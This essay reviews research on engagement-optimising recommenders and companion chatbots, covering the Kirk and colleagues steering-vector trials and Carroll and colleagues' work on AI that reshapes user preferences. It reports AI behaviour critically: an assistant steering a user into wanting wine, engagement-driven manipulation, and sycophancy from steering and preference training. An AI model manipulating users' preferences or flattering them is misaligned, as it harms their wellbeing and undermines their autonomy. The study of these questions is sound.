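Even a platform designed only to make its users happy could make them worse off. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

Their user has two sides, rather like the planner and doers in Thaler and Shefrin's theory of self-control. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that her reflective side still wants more. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v to her on average, and after that further items are worth nothing. Every item also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. The average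 value of a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

and the average number of items she watches is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform tries out some changes:

| Content | Items watched per visit | Value of a visit to her |
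| --- | --- | --- |
| At first (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer (q = 0.89) | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.85) | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

A platform that recorded only the length of her visits couldn't distinguish the second row from the third. If it kept changing its content to make her want more, it would record longer and longer visits until she suddenly deleted the app.

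Moreish content isn't always bad for her, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v is 2 + 0.8p instead of a fixed 2, her visits are worth most when p is 0.5, where she watches 6 items and gains 6. But a platform that maximised the length of her visits would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches nearly 14 items and gains nothing.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so if she visits, visits must be worth something to her on average. That assumption is doubtful for someone with an addiction, who may open a betting app because a notification has triggered an urge. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that their model, unlike Becker and Murphy's, leaves out the effects of past use.

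### Return visits

If opening an app is a more deliberate act than continuing to scroll, a platform might learn more from whether people come back than from how long they stay. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, develop this idea while allowing that people also return on impulse. They assume that the pull of a moreish session fades quickly, whereas a useful session makes people more likely to return for a long time afterwards. The rate at which a user returns at time t is

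rate(t) = μ + Σ [α₁·β₁·e^(−β₁(t−s)) + α₂·β₂·e^(−β₂(t−s))]

The sum runs over her past visits, each at some time s, and μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. A session leads to α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness, and the two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂. The crucial assumption is that the impulse effect fades faster, so β₁ is greater than β₂.

Suppose that α₁ and α₂ are both 0.4, that β₁ is 2 a day and that β₂ is 0.1 a day. Just after a session, impulse adds 0.8 visits a day to her rate and usefulness adds only 0.04. Three days later, impulse adds about 0.002 and usefulness about 0.03. A return within the hour is therefore weak evidence that the session was useful, while a return on the third day is much better evidence. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough data of this kind would reveal both effects. In their simulations,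 recommendations based on estimated usefulness served users much better than those based on engagement, but they have not tried the method on real users.

They also say that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. Addiction may reverse their main assumption, because cues can still trigger sensitized "wanting" long after the last use. If a gambler relapses after two months away, this method would treat his return as a sign that gambling is useful to him. Conversely, a good app for learning to sleep better might lose its users because it worked.

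### Ratings and choices

Anwar and colleagues combine two signals instead of looking for one good one. They give each item an enrichment, u, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, v, which is its immediate appeal. (This v is not the v in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.) The user picks whichever available option has the highest choice score:

choice score = c·u + (1 − c)·v

Her rating of an item after consuming it depends on a feedback score:

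feedback score = f·u + (1 − f)·v

The weights c and f lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that f is greater than c, so that enrichment counts for more when people rate things than when they choose them. Their reason is that rating usually involves more reflection.

Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 has a choice score of 3.5 and a feedback score of 6.5. A reel of stunts with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8 has the opposite scores, so the user watches the stunts and gives the documentary the higher rating. An observer who knew both scores and both weights could work backwards:

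u = [(1 − c)·feedback score − (1 − f)·choice score] / (f − c)

For the documentary, this gives (0.75 × 6.5 − 0.25 × 3.5)/0.5 = 8, which is correct.

The formula fails if f equals c, because the two scores are then the same and the ratings add no information to the choices. The result is worse if f is smaller than c. Suppose the user chooses carefully but rates things by how exciting they were, so that c is 0.75 and f is 0.25. An observer that swapped these weights would give the documentary an enrichment of 2 and the stunts an enrichment of 8, yet still predict all her choices and ratings correctly. Only the assumption that f is greater than c identifies u as the value and v as the temptation. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer can't avoid.

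Even when f is greater than c, treating ratings as pure enrichment can rank items in the wrong order. If f is 0.75, an item with enrichment 5 and temptation 10 has a feedback score of 6.25, while an item with enrichment 6 and temptation 2 scores only 5.

Anwar and colleagues' test on real data doesn't check these assumptions. They used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, and assumed that the ratings reflect only enrichment (f = 1). MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so they simulated those data. They then estimated each film's temptation and ran their recommender in a simulation that treated the estimates as true. It beat recommenders based on ratings alone or clicks alone. This shows that the method works if the model is right, but they leave testing the assumptions to future work.

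For addiction, the timing of the rating would matter a lot, because a drinker may rate the same evening quite differently at the time and the next morning.

Knowing the enrichment of every item still wouldn't be enough to make good recommendations, because people ignore things that don't tempt them. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. (He or she finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.) Their recommender therefore picks the item with the highest

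P(she chooses it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × the enrichment of what she would do instead

Suppose she would choose the documentary 10 per cent of the time, the stunts 90 per cent of the time, and a lively science show with an enrichment of 5 about 70 per cent of the time. If she would otherwise be gambling online, with an enrichment of 1, the documentary scores 1.7, the stunts 1.9 and the science show 3.8, so the science show is the best recommendation. If she would otherwise be revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9, the documentary scores 8.9, the stunts 2.7 and the science show 6.2. The documentary is then the best recommendation, because she will probably ignore it and go back to her revision. A platform would have to know what its users do when they leave, and Anwar and colleagues suggest using short surveys to find out.

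### Leaving it to the user

Users could also correct the system themselves, by ignoring what they don't value until it stops appearing. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a user must look to benefit from doing this. In his model, her reflective side decides whether to start on an item, her impulsive side decides how long she stays, and the system is designed to keep her there as long as possible. For example, a user might want calm music while she works but also love a singer whose songs distract her. If she plays those songs whenever the system recommends them, it will keep recommending them. Refusing them means giving up some enjoyment now in return for calmer music later.

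When other users' habits push the system towards the tempting item, she will refuse it only if she plans over more than this many steps:

r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)]

Here r is the reward she gets from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she must look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, she must look more than 20 steps ahead, because she gains so little from each refusal. A less patient user gives in, and the system keeps pursuing its own objective.

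A button that let her signal her dislike with little inconvenience would help. Suppose that the inconvenience of pressing it counts as 1, that calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, and that the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music. The button then reduces the number of steps from 5 to 3.5. Shirali's results are theoretical, and they assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that their reflective side fully controls whether to start. People with addictions often find that control the hardest to keep, so the people who had to do the most steering would be the least able to do it.

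Existing controls do little to relieve users of this burden. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rarely use buttons such as "See less often", and that the buttons often have little effect when they do. Carroll and colleagues built a recommender that accepts requests in plain language. A language model estimates how well each item fits the request, and the system adds that estimate, with an adjustable weight, to its usual engagement score. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, and engagement didn't fall.

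Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user who asks not to see political content after 8 p.m. This resembles the limits that Allcott and colleagues' participants set on their phones, since the user makes the request in advance about a time when she expects to choose badly, so it may be more informative than her clicks. But a user gives up nothing by making a request, and one who asks for history lectures may just like to think of herself as someone who watches them.

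For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with poor sources. The news feed these participants designed for an imaginary person was more reliable than one built for engagement, and they found it more satisfying. They balanced accuracy and diversity against what the person would find entertaining and relevant. The study can't show how common the gap is, because it excluded people whose words and behaviour agreed. Designing a feed for someone else is also easier than using it oneself when tired.

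### Companions that people can't put down

Chatbots raise the same problem in a more personal form. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily.

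Some chatbot users describe themselves as addicted. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments and found three patterns: losing oneself in role-play, relying on the chatbot as a companion, and endlessly asking it questions. Many of the accounts included familiar signs of addiction, such as relapse and conflict with the rest of life. The researchers had searched for people discussing addiction, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common it is among chatbot users.

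Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, looked for such signs in a much larger collection of 248,830 posts, inferring them from the text without diagnosing anyone. Users with an AI soulmate tended to describe strong attachment, but those who used a chatbot as a coach or guardian more often described disruption to their daily lives and offline relationships. So the strength of a user's attachment may be a poor guide to whether their use is harming them. One user felt anxious whenever she was away from her AI boyfriend, but felt bad while chatting with him because he was fake. Someone who saw only how often she logged in would probably conclude that she was enjoying herself.

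### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues ran two randomised trials, with 3,534 people in total, to test whether a chatbot's manner can cause such a pattern. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model, whose internal numbers anyone can download and alter. They made it more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The five settings ranged from −1, where the model was cold and formal, to +1, where it was warm and humorous, talked about its feelings and showed interest in the user. At 0 it behaved as usual.

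In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a model that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

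After each conversation, people in the main trial rated the AI from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Engagement ratings for the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about 3 points over the twenty sessions, while ratings for the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points a session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the relationship-avoiding versions.

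Attachment changed in the opposite direction. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations with the AI were over, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the month in every group, somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the AI. At the end, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely than other participants to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-session trial, the corresponding difference a month later was too small to distinguish from zero.

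Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved as if set to about +0.3.

The month of talking to a warm AI produced no measurable gain in psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was statistically significant. People felt a little better just after talking to a warm AI, but this effect shrank too. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

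These comparisons are between warm and cold AI, so they don't show whether talking to an AI was better than not talking to one. To study that, Kirk and colleagues compared people who had talked to the AI daily for a month with people who had talked to it once. The comparison suggests that a month of political conversations was associated with better emotional health, and a month of emotional conversations with no change. But the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random, and people willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from the rest in ways that could explain these results.

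### What the 23 per cent means

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking (how engaging and likeable they found the AI) and their separation distress rose or fell over the month:

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0 per cent whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. This figure covers every version of the AI, including the coldest, and the main analysis counted any rise or fall, however small. Distress rose in 68.2 per cent of people and liking fell in 41.1 per cent, so if the two changes had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have been in this group by chance (0.682 × 0.411). The actual share is lower because liking and distress tended to move together. On its own, the 23.0 per cent isn't evidence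 that liking and distress had become disconnected.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking ("warm") AI instead of a relationship-avoiding ("cold") one, one more person showed the dependency pattern. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that roughly 25 per cent of people with a warm AI showed the pattern, compared with 21 per cent of people with a cold one. When the warm AI discussed emotional topics and the cold AI discussed politics, the difference was one extra person in 11. So the AI's manner probably made some difference, but most people who showed the pattern with a warm AI might well have shown it with a cold one.

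### Is sadness at parting "wanting"?

Kirk and colleagues use separation distress to measure "wanting" when they sort people into these groups. But "wanting" in the neuroscientific sense is a cue-triggered pull that need not be conscious. Sadness that something has ended is a conscious feeling that seems closer to attachment, and people feel it about holidays and good novels without being driven to pursue anything. Kirk and colleagues asked a better question in the same survey, which was whether people wished they could talk to the AI between the daily sessions. This resembles craving, though it is still a report of a conscious wish.

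The timing of the increase suggests another explanation. Separation distress rose mainly in the fourth and last week. Participants were asked how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. In the first three weeks the conversations were only stopping for the weekend, but in the fourth, participants were about to lose the AI for good. They might have given a higher answer then even if their attachment hadn't changed. This doesn't explain why distress rose faster with the warmer versions, but that extra rise was small.

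The trial also recorded very little pursuit. The researchers scheduled the conversations and paid people for them, so nobody could show "wanting" by opening the app at midnight or neglecting something else to use it. The closest measure came at the end, when the researchers told participants that they would shut down the servers, then let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent did so, with similar overall rates in the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups. Those who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress, so the choice probably reflects some attachment as well as politeness.

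The steering vector made the model friendlier, but at the warmest settings the researchers tested, it also made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Some of the effects may therefore come from flattery. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models of the time, and people may respond differently to a more capable companion. The participants were ordinary British adults, most of whom had not used AI for companionship in the previous year. The trial is good evidence about how such people react to a month of brief conversations, but it provides little evidence about the heavy users who describe themselves as addicted.

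In a stronger test, participants would use a chatbot as much or as little as they liked for several months, without being paid. Researchers could record how often notifications brought participants back, what they gave up to continue, how much they enjoyed each conversation and whether they had tried to cut down. If return visits rose while enjoyment fell, that would be closer to what incentive-sensitization theory predicts. It would also be a direct problem for any system that treats return visits as a sign of value.

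Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between answers in single conversations, but Kirk and colleagues found that a warm AI's advantage is greatest in the first conversation. A developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate nearly threefold how much more engaging people find a warm AI after a month.

### What developers say they aim for

Two leading developers have published guidelines in which they reject engagement as a goal in itself or warn against some of its effects. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants its chatbot to have. In it, Anthropic warns that technology can serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. We return to such a friend because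 they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Anthropic thinks relying on Claude can be fine if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide that support while helping the person find it elsewhere too.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with a section on users' real-world ties. Under this section, the assistant should support people's connections with the wider world, even when they see the assistant as a companion, and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on it.

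These policies describe what the companies want and are not evidence of how their models behave. Training could still reward a model for being liked in the moment. A model that tried to follow the policies would also have to work out which kind of reliance a user had. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night may be getting through a divorce with its help, or he may have stopped answering his friends' calls. He would talk to it equally often in both cases, and he might praise it just as warmly. The chatbot could ask about his friends, but he may tell it that everything is fine because he wants to keep talking.

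## Arguments over which signal an AI should follow

Suppose the chatbot learned that the lonely man who talks to it every night longs for the conversations, enjoys them less than he used to, and thinks he should be calling his friends instead. Its developer would still have to decide which of these facts the chatbot should act on. Measuring a signal better doesn't determine whether it has authority, meaning that the AI ought to follow it when it conflicts with other signals.

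Developers can unknowingly decide which signal an AI should follow by building the system around whatever is easiest to record. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), most work on making AI serve human values treats those values as preferences, sometimes openly and sometimes under the name of "reward" or "utility".

### Choices

The main reason to follow people's choices is respect for the people making them. A shopkeeper who refused to sell a woman wine because he doubted she would enjoy it would be overstepping, even if he were right. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest that choices may deserve to guide policy simply because they are the person's own, whether or not they reveal an underlying preference. On this view, an observer can count the woman's purchase in favour of the wine without knowing why she made it. Bernheim also thinks that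 measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties, so an economist who gave up on choices would have no easy alternative.

A heroin user is a hard case for an AI that tries to respect people's choices. If he buys heroin on Friday and books himself into a clinic on Monday, helping with one choice would undermine the other, and respect for choices doesn't settle which one the AI should help with. Respect for choices is an even worse guide if the AI caused the choice, as in the heroin model, where the AI forces a dose on someone and then satisfies the craving that follows.

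### Pleasure and reward

An AI has some reason to follow pleasure, since a drinker who enjoys her wine gets something good from it even if she disapproves of her drinking. But a man with a cheap, steady supply of heroin might enjoy it every day and not miss the friendships and work he has let go. An AI that followed pleasure would keep him supplied, and might see reason to introduce other people to the drug. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could reply that most people would enjoy their lives more with friends and good health. That is probably true, but the objection to this man's life would then depend on a forecast that could be wrong.

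In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers a broader target, the human reward function, which he describes as a person's innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of company count as good from the start, and injury and illness as bad, but people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

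Butlin judges a target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Human reward does fairly well, provided the social rewards require real friends. A high-reward life would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It would probably also include knowledge and skill, since psychologists think people find learning and exploring rewarding in themselves. The man with the heroin might score badly on reward because he has no friends, even though he doesn't miss them.

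He might also score well, depending on where reward comes from. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, an agent receives its reward signal from outside, whereas a brain has to generate its own. If the signal is what counts, electrical stimulation of the brain could produce a high-reward life, and so perhaps could a drug that acts on the same circuits. Butlin adds that nobody knows how reward relates to pleasure, and that people seem to have several learning systems, which may not share one reward function or may not have reward functions at all. An AI that aimed at human reward would first have to answer these questions, and some possible answers would favour the heroin.

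### Willing and unwilling addicts

Reflective approval seems to handle the case of the heroin user better. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who desires his drug but also desires not to be moved by that desire. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, distinguishes first-order desires, which we have spontaneously, from second-order desires, which we endorse on reflection, and considers people more authentic when the two agree. An AI that helped the unwilling addict avoid the drug would be taking his side against an urge he rejects.

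Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is just as dependent but glad of it, and who would try to restore his addiction if it began to fade. The two addicts might buy the same amount on the same days. An AI that followed approval would help the unwilling addict quit and the willing one keep his supply. Many people would object to helping the willing addict do this, but if he understands what the drug is doing to him, the case for overriding him is much weaker than for someone who has never considered its effects.

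Frankfurt's account doesn't explain why second-order desires should take priority. Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. He instead gave authority to what a person judges worthwhile, which is what "valuing" means in the squash player's case. Watson's account seems better, since a judgement can at least rest on reasons.

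But a person's judgement can also come from other people. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. At law school, she might have said sincerely that she wanted to be a lawyer. Someone whose parents mistreated her may calmly believe that she doesn't deserve to be happy. Someone from a strict teetotal family may enjoy a weekly glass of wine that does her no harm, yet think it wicked. An AI that followed approval would help her give up the wine. Waiting until people are calm removes the influence of a craving, but it does little about a belief they have held since childhood.

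Asking people what they approve of can also change their answers. Brown suggests that the lawyer may form her wish to paint only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in her present job. That conversation probably helped her, but an AI that asks millions of people such questions will help shape what they say.

### Combining three scores

Since each signal fails in its own way, an AI might use all of them. In 2018 a group of writers on AI proposed that an AI give every situation three scores. It would infer liking from people's faces, "wanting" from their behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and approval from what they said, then put the scores on a common scale and combine them by a rule.

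Here is how this might work for the drinker on her way home, with invented scores from −10 to 10:

| Her evening | Liking | "Wanting" (from choices) | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the shop and buys wine | 6 | 8 | −3 |
| Passes the shop and resists | −2 | −6 | 8 |
| Goes home another way | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The simplest rules use only one score. The proposal also includes two that use all three. One prefers the evening that is closest to a perfect 10 on every measure:

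score = −(10 − liking)² − (10 − wanting)² − (10 − approval)²

Because the distances are squared, one very low score greatly lowers the evening's overall score. Under the other rule, the evening gets the lowest of its three scores if that score is below −5. Otherwise, it gets its approval score if that is below 0, and the average of all three if it isn't.

| Rule | Buys wine | Resists | Another way home | Best evening |
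| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wanting" only | 8 | −6 | 0 | buys wine |
| Approval only | −3 | 8 | 6 | resists |
| Closest to 10 on everything | −189 | −404 | −197 | buys wine |
| In stages | −3 | −6 | 2.3 | another way home |

The same measurements support all three evenings, so the result depends on who chooses the rule. A small measurement error can also change it. If her approval of buying wine were −4 instead of −3, the third rule would give it −216 and send her home another way.

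The rule in stages looks the most sensible here, but it breaks one of the proposal's own conditions, which the proposal presents it as meeting. The condition is that a rule should never rank an option below another that is worse on all three measures. Under this rule, an option that scores −3, −3 and 1 gets its average, about −1.7, while one that scores −4, −4 and −1 gets its approval score of −1 and wins. A designer could fix this, but the "wanting" score would be harder to fix, because choices reflect everything that moves a person. If someone buys wine partly because she enjoys it, her enjoyment counts in both the "wanting" and "liking" scores.

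### Leaving out suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel would still rely on people's choices, but would not treat them all alike. In their basic method, one option is better than another for a person if she never picks the second when the first is available. The drinker picks wine at six o'clock, but picks no wine when she asks her friend to hold her money. She doesn't always choose the same option, so the method doesn't rank them. An advantage of the method is that it never overrules anyone, but it gives no answer in cases like this one, where an AI needs one.

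They therefore suggest leaving out choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, where traffic comes from at home. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit by a car, because they would have chosen differently if they had looked the other way. Evidence other than choices, including brain research, can show which choices are suspect, and they would use the remaining choices to judge what is better.

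Addiction is one of their main examples because they think drug cues disrupt an addict's forecasts of reward. An observer should therefore disregard the choices people make near those cues and rely on their other choices, such as commitments made in advance. In the drinker's case, the observer would rely on her request to her friend rather than her purchase outside the shop.

Whether this is fair to her depends on how we classify her craving. Bernheim and Rangel don't treat hunger as a reason to discount a choice, because a sandwich is in effect a different good when someone is hungry than when they are full. If craving works the same way, wine is worth more to her at six o'clock than at breakfast, and her choice at six should count. If craving is more like looking the wrong way for traffic, her choice should be discounted. Evidence that the shop sign triggers dopamine release doesn't settle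 the question, because food cues do that too.

The comparison with the pedestrian is also imperfect, because he doesn't know the car is coming, while an addict may know precisely what the drug will do and take it anyway. Bernheim and Rangel partly allow for this in a footnote suggesting that it may also matter if something prevents people from doing what they mean to do. That description seems to fit addiction better than a failure to understand the options does, but it makes the method more dependent on knowing what the addict meant to do.

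### Is there a rational self to recover?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the idea of correcting people's choices to find out what they really prefer. They think it assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who take this approach try to work out what the inner agent would choose, but they offer no psychological account of that agent.

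They illustrate this with a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. Even knowing exactly how the cake would taste and what the fruit would do for his health, SuperReasoner may find that neither is better overall, and if so he makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front. Joe may therefore have no "true" preference between cake and fruit for correction to uncover.

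This is a strong objection to an AI that assumes every inconsistency hides a consistent preference. It is weaker for the unwilling addict, who minds a great deal what he ends up choosing, unlike Joe, who doesn't mind which dessert he gets. Infante and colleagues grant that a model with two conflicting systems is perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, or who avoid cues for fear of relapse. The objection also applies less to Bernheim and Rangel than to some other economists, because their method leaves options unranked if the remaining choices still conflict.

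Another reply, in *The econ within or the econ above*, is that corrected preferences need not belong to an inner agent with special powers of reasoning. The standard could be whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how she arrived at them. For the drinker, one could ask which preference about wine fits best with the rest of what she cares about. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but several preferences might fit equally well.

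Infante and colleagues suggest that economists who want to keep the usual methods could aim only to make inconsistent choices consistent enough for a model to use, without claiming to have discovered what the person really wants. An AI could do the same, as long as it didn't treat the result as a reason to overrule the person.

### The price of a smoker's lost pleasure

Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this disagreement when they assessed rules meant to reduce smoking. They counted better health as a benefit, then deducted an amount for the pleasure smokers would lose. The deduction was based on consumer surplus, the most a buyer would pay for something minus its price.

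Consumer surplus depends on how much people would pay, not on why. It is therefore the same for two drinkers who would pay the same amount for a drink, even if one would pay mainly because the drink does her good and the other mainly because of a cue. The second drinker may be worse off for buying it.

UCSF's *Broad Range of Economists Agree That FDA's Use of Consumer Surplus Is Wrong* (2014) reports that the FDA cut the estimated health benefits of graphic warning labels by 50 per cent, and those of a 2014 proposal to extend its authority to e-cigarettes, cigars and other products by 70 per cent. Under the second deduction, a health improvement worth $100,000 counted as $30,000. The Washington Examiner's *Pricing pleasure at FDA* reports that, in one revision, the agency estimated that lost pleasure would offset between 10 and 93 per cent of a rule's health benefits.

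Suppose a rule brings $100 million in health benefits and costs companies $20 million. Deducting 10 per cent of the health benefits leaves a net gain of $70 million, while deducting 93 per cent leaves a net loss of $13 million. An agency could justify almost any decision by choosing a deduction within that range.

UCSF reports that none of the outside economists Reuters contacted supported the 70 per cent deduction, including Jonathan Gruber, whose work the FDA had cited to justify it. The Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. to roll back 'lost pleasure' approach on health rules* quotes two economists from a government working group on the question. Joseph Newhouse said that consumer surplus usually assumes a rational consumer, which is strange for something addictive or something people start in adolescence. Kenneth Warner said that most smokers regret having started and wish they could quit, so they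 would be more satisfied if they did. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…* describes a paper in which another group of economists concluded that the FDA should leave out nearly all the lost pleasure, because many smokers get little enjoyment from smoking and mostly want to avoid withdrawal.

Others defended the deduction. The Reason Foundation's *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations* agrees that children can't properly have a consumer surplus but objects to treating adults like children. Economists at the FDA and the White House budget office went further, according to the Lincoln Daily News. They argued in a journal article that the benefits of rules to reduce the use of junk food and alcohol should be cut by up to 99 per cent because people enjoy those things so much.

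Both sides were arguing partly about pleasure, which neither had measured. The FDA inferred it from what smokers buy, while Warner inferred it from the regret they report. The FDA defended itself by noting that nearly all economic studies of smoking assume smokers find it pleasurable. But a smoker may enjoy cigarettes and still regret smoking, as many drinkers seem to do with alcohol. The economists who stressed withdrawal were right that relief from it is a poor reason to keep someone smoking, but people who quit still go through withdrawal, and an honest account would include it as a temporary harm. A teenager who never starts because of a rule avoids that harm, so using one percentage for everybody was probably a mistake, whatever its size.

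In 2015 the government moved to roll back the approach, but when the FDA proposed in January 2025 to limit the nicotine in cigarettes, it still listed costs to the consumers affected.

### People whose preferences change

The arguments so far mostly take a person's preferences as fixed, even if they conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI that may change those preferences. In their example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant aims to satisfy her in the long run, it might do best to soothe her health worries until she is happy eating badly. She would then approve of the result, although it would have horrified her at the start.

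Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI assistant might have. A simplified example shows how they differ. Suppose that on each of four evenings an assistant can order wine for a drinker or do nothing. She is in a drinking mood the day after she has wine and a sober mood otherwise, although real addictions don't fade in a day. In a drinking mood she rates any evening with wine at 10, and in a sober mood at −10. She rates any evening without wine at 0 in both moods.

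| What the assistant tries to maximise | She starts sober | She starts in a drinking mood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her rating of each evening at the time, over all four | wine every evening | wine every evening |
| Her rating of all four evenings at the end | wine every evening | wine every evening |
| The rating her first self would give | no wine | wine every evening |
| The rating she would give each evening if the assistant had done nothing before | no wine | wine on the first evening only |
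| Her rating at the time, without altering how her moods would develop | no wine | no wine |
| Her rating of the present evening only | no wine | wine every evening |
| The rating of one self chosen in advance, here the sober one | no wine | no wine |
| An improvement that both selves accept | no wine | no wine |

In the top row, the assistant accepts a rating of −10 on the first evening to get 10 on each of the other three, for a total of 20. It makes her want wine because she is then easier to please. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective. They compare the second row to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them, and think this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

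Letting her first self decide is safer only if she happens to start sober. If she starts in a drinking mood, the assistant keeps her in it. Serving someone's considered ambitions can also turn out badly for them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition talks him into the poet's life, which he then hates, and it keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that.

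The last row is their own suggestion. The assistant may act only if every self she could become would be at least as well off as if the assistant had done nothing. This rules out turning her into a drinker, but it would also rule out most help for someone who already drinks. Suppose she will buy wine every evening unless the assistant blocks the purchases. Her sober self would welcome the block and her drinking self would object, so the assistant does nothing and she goes on drinking.

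Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or make the AI too cautious to be very useful. They also show that the structure of a case may not reveal whether the influence is acceptable. The same numbers can describe an AI that draws someone into conspiracy theories or one that has a good effect on him, much as the heroin model looked harmless when socks replaced heroin. The designer therefore has to bring in a judgement about alcohol or conspiracy theories from outside the model.

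### Leaving the conflict open and asking

An AI could also ask the person instead of resolving the conflict by itself. The 2018 proposal allows for this, treating disagreement between liking, "wanting" and approval as a sign that a measurement may be wrong and a reason to check with the person. If the drinker's assistant noticed that she orders wine most evenings and has twice said she wants to stop, it could mention both facts and ask what she would like it to do.

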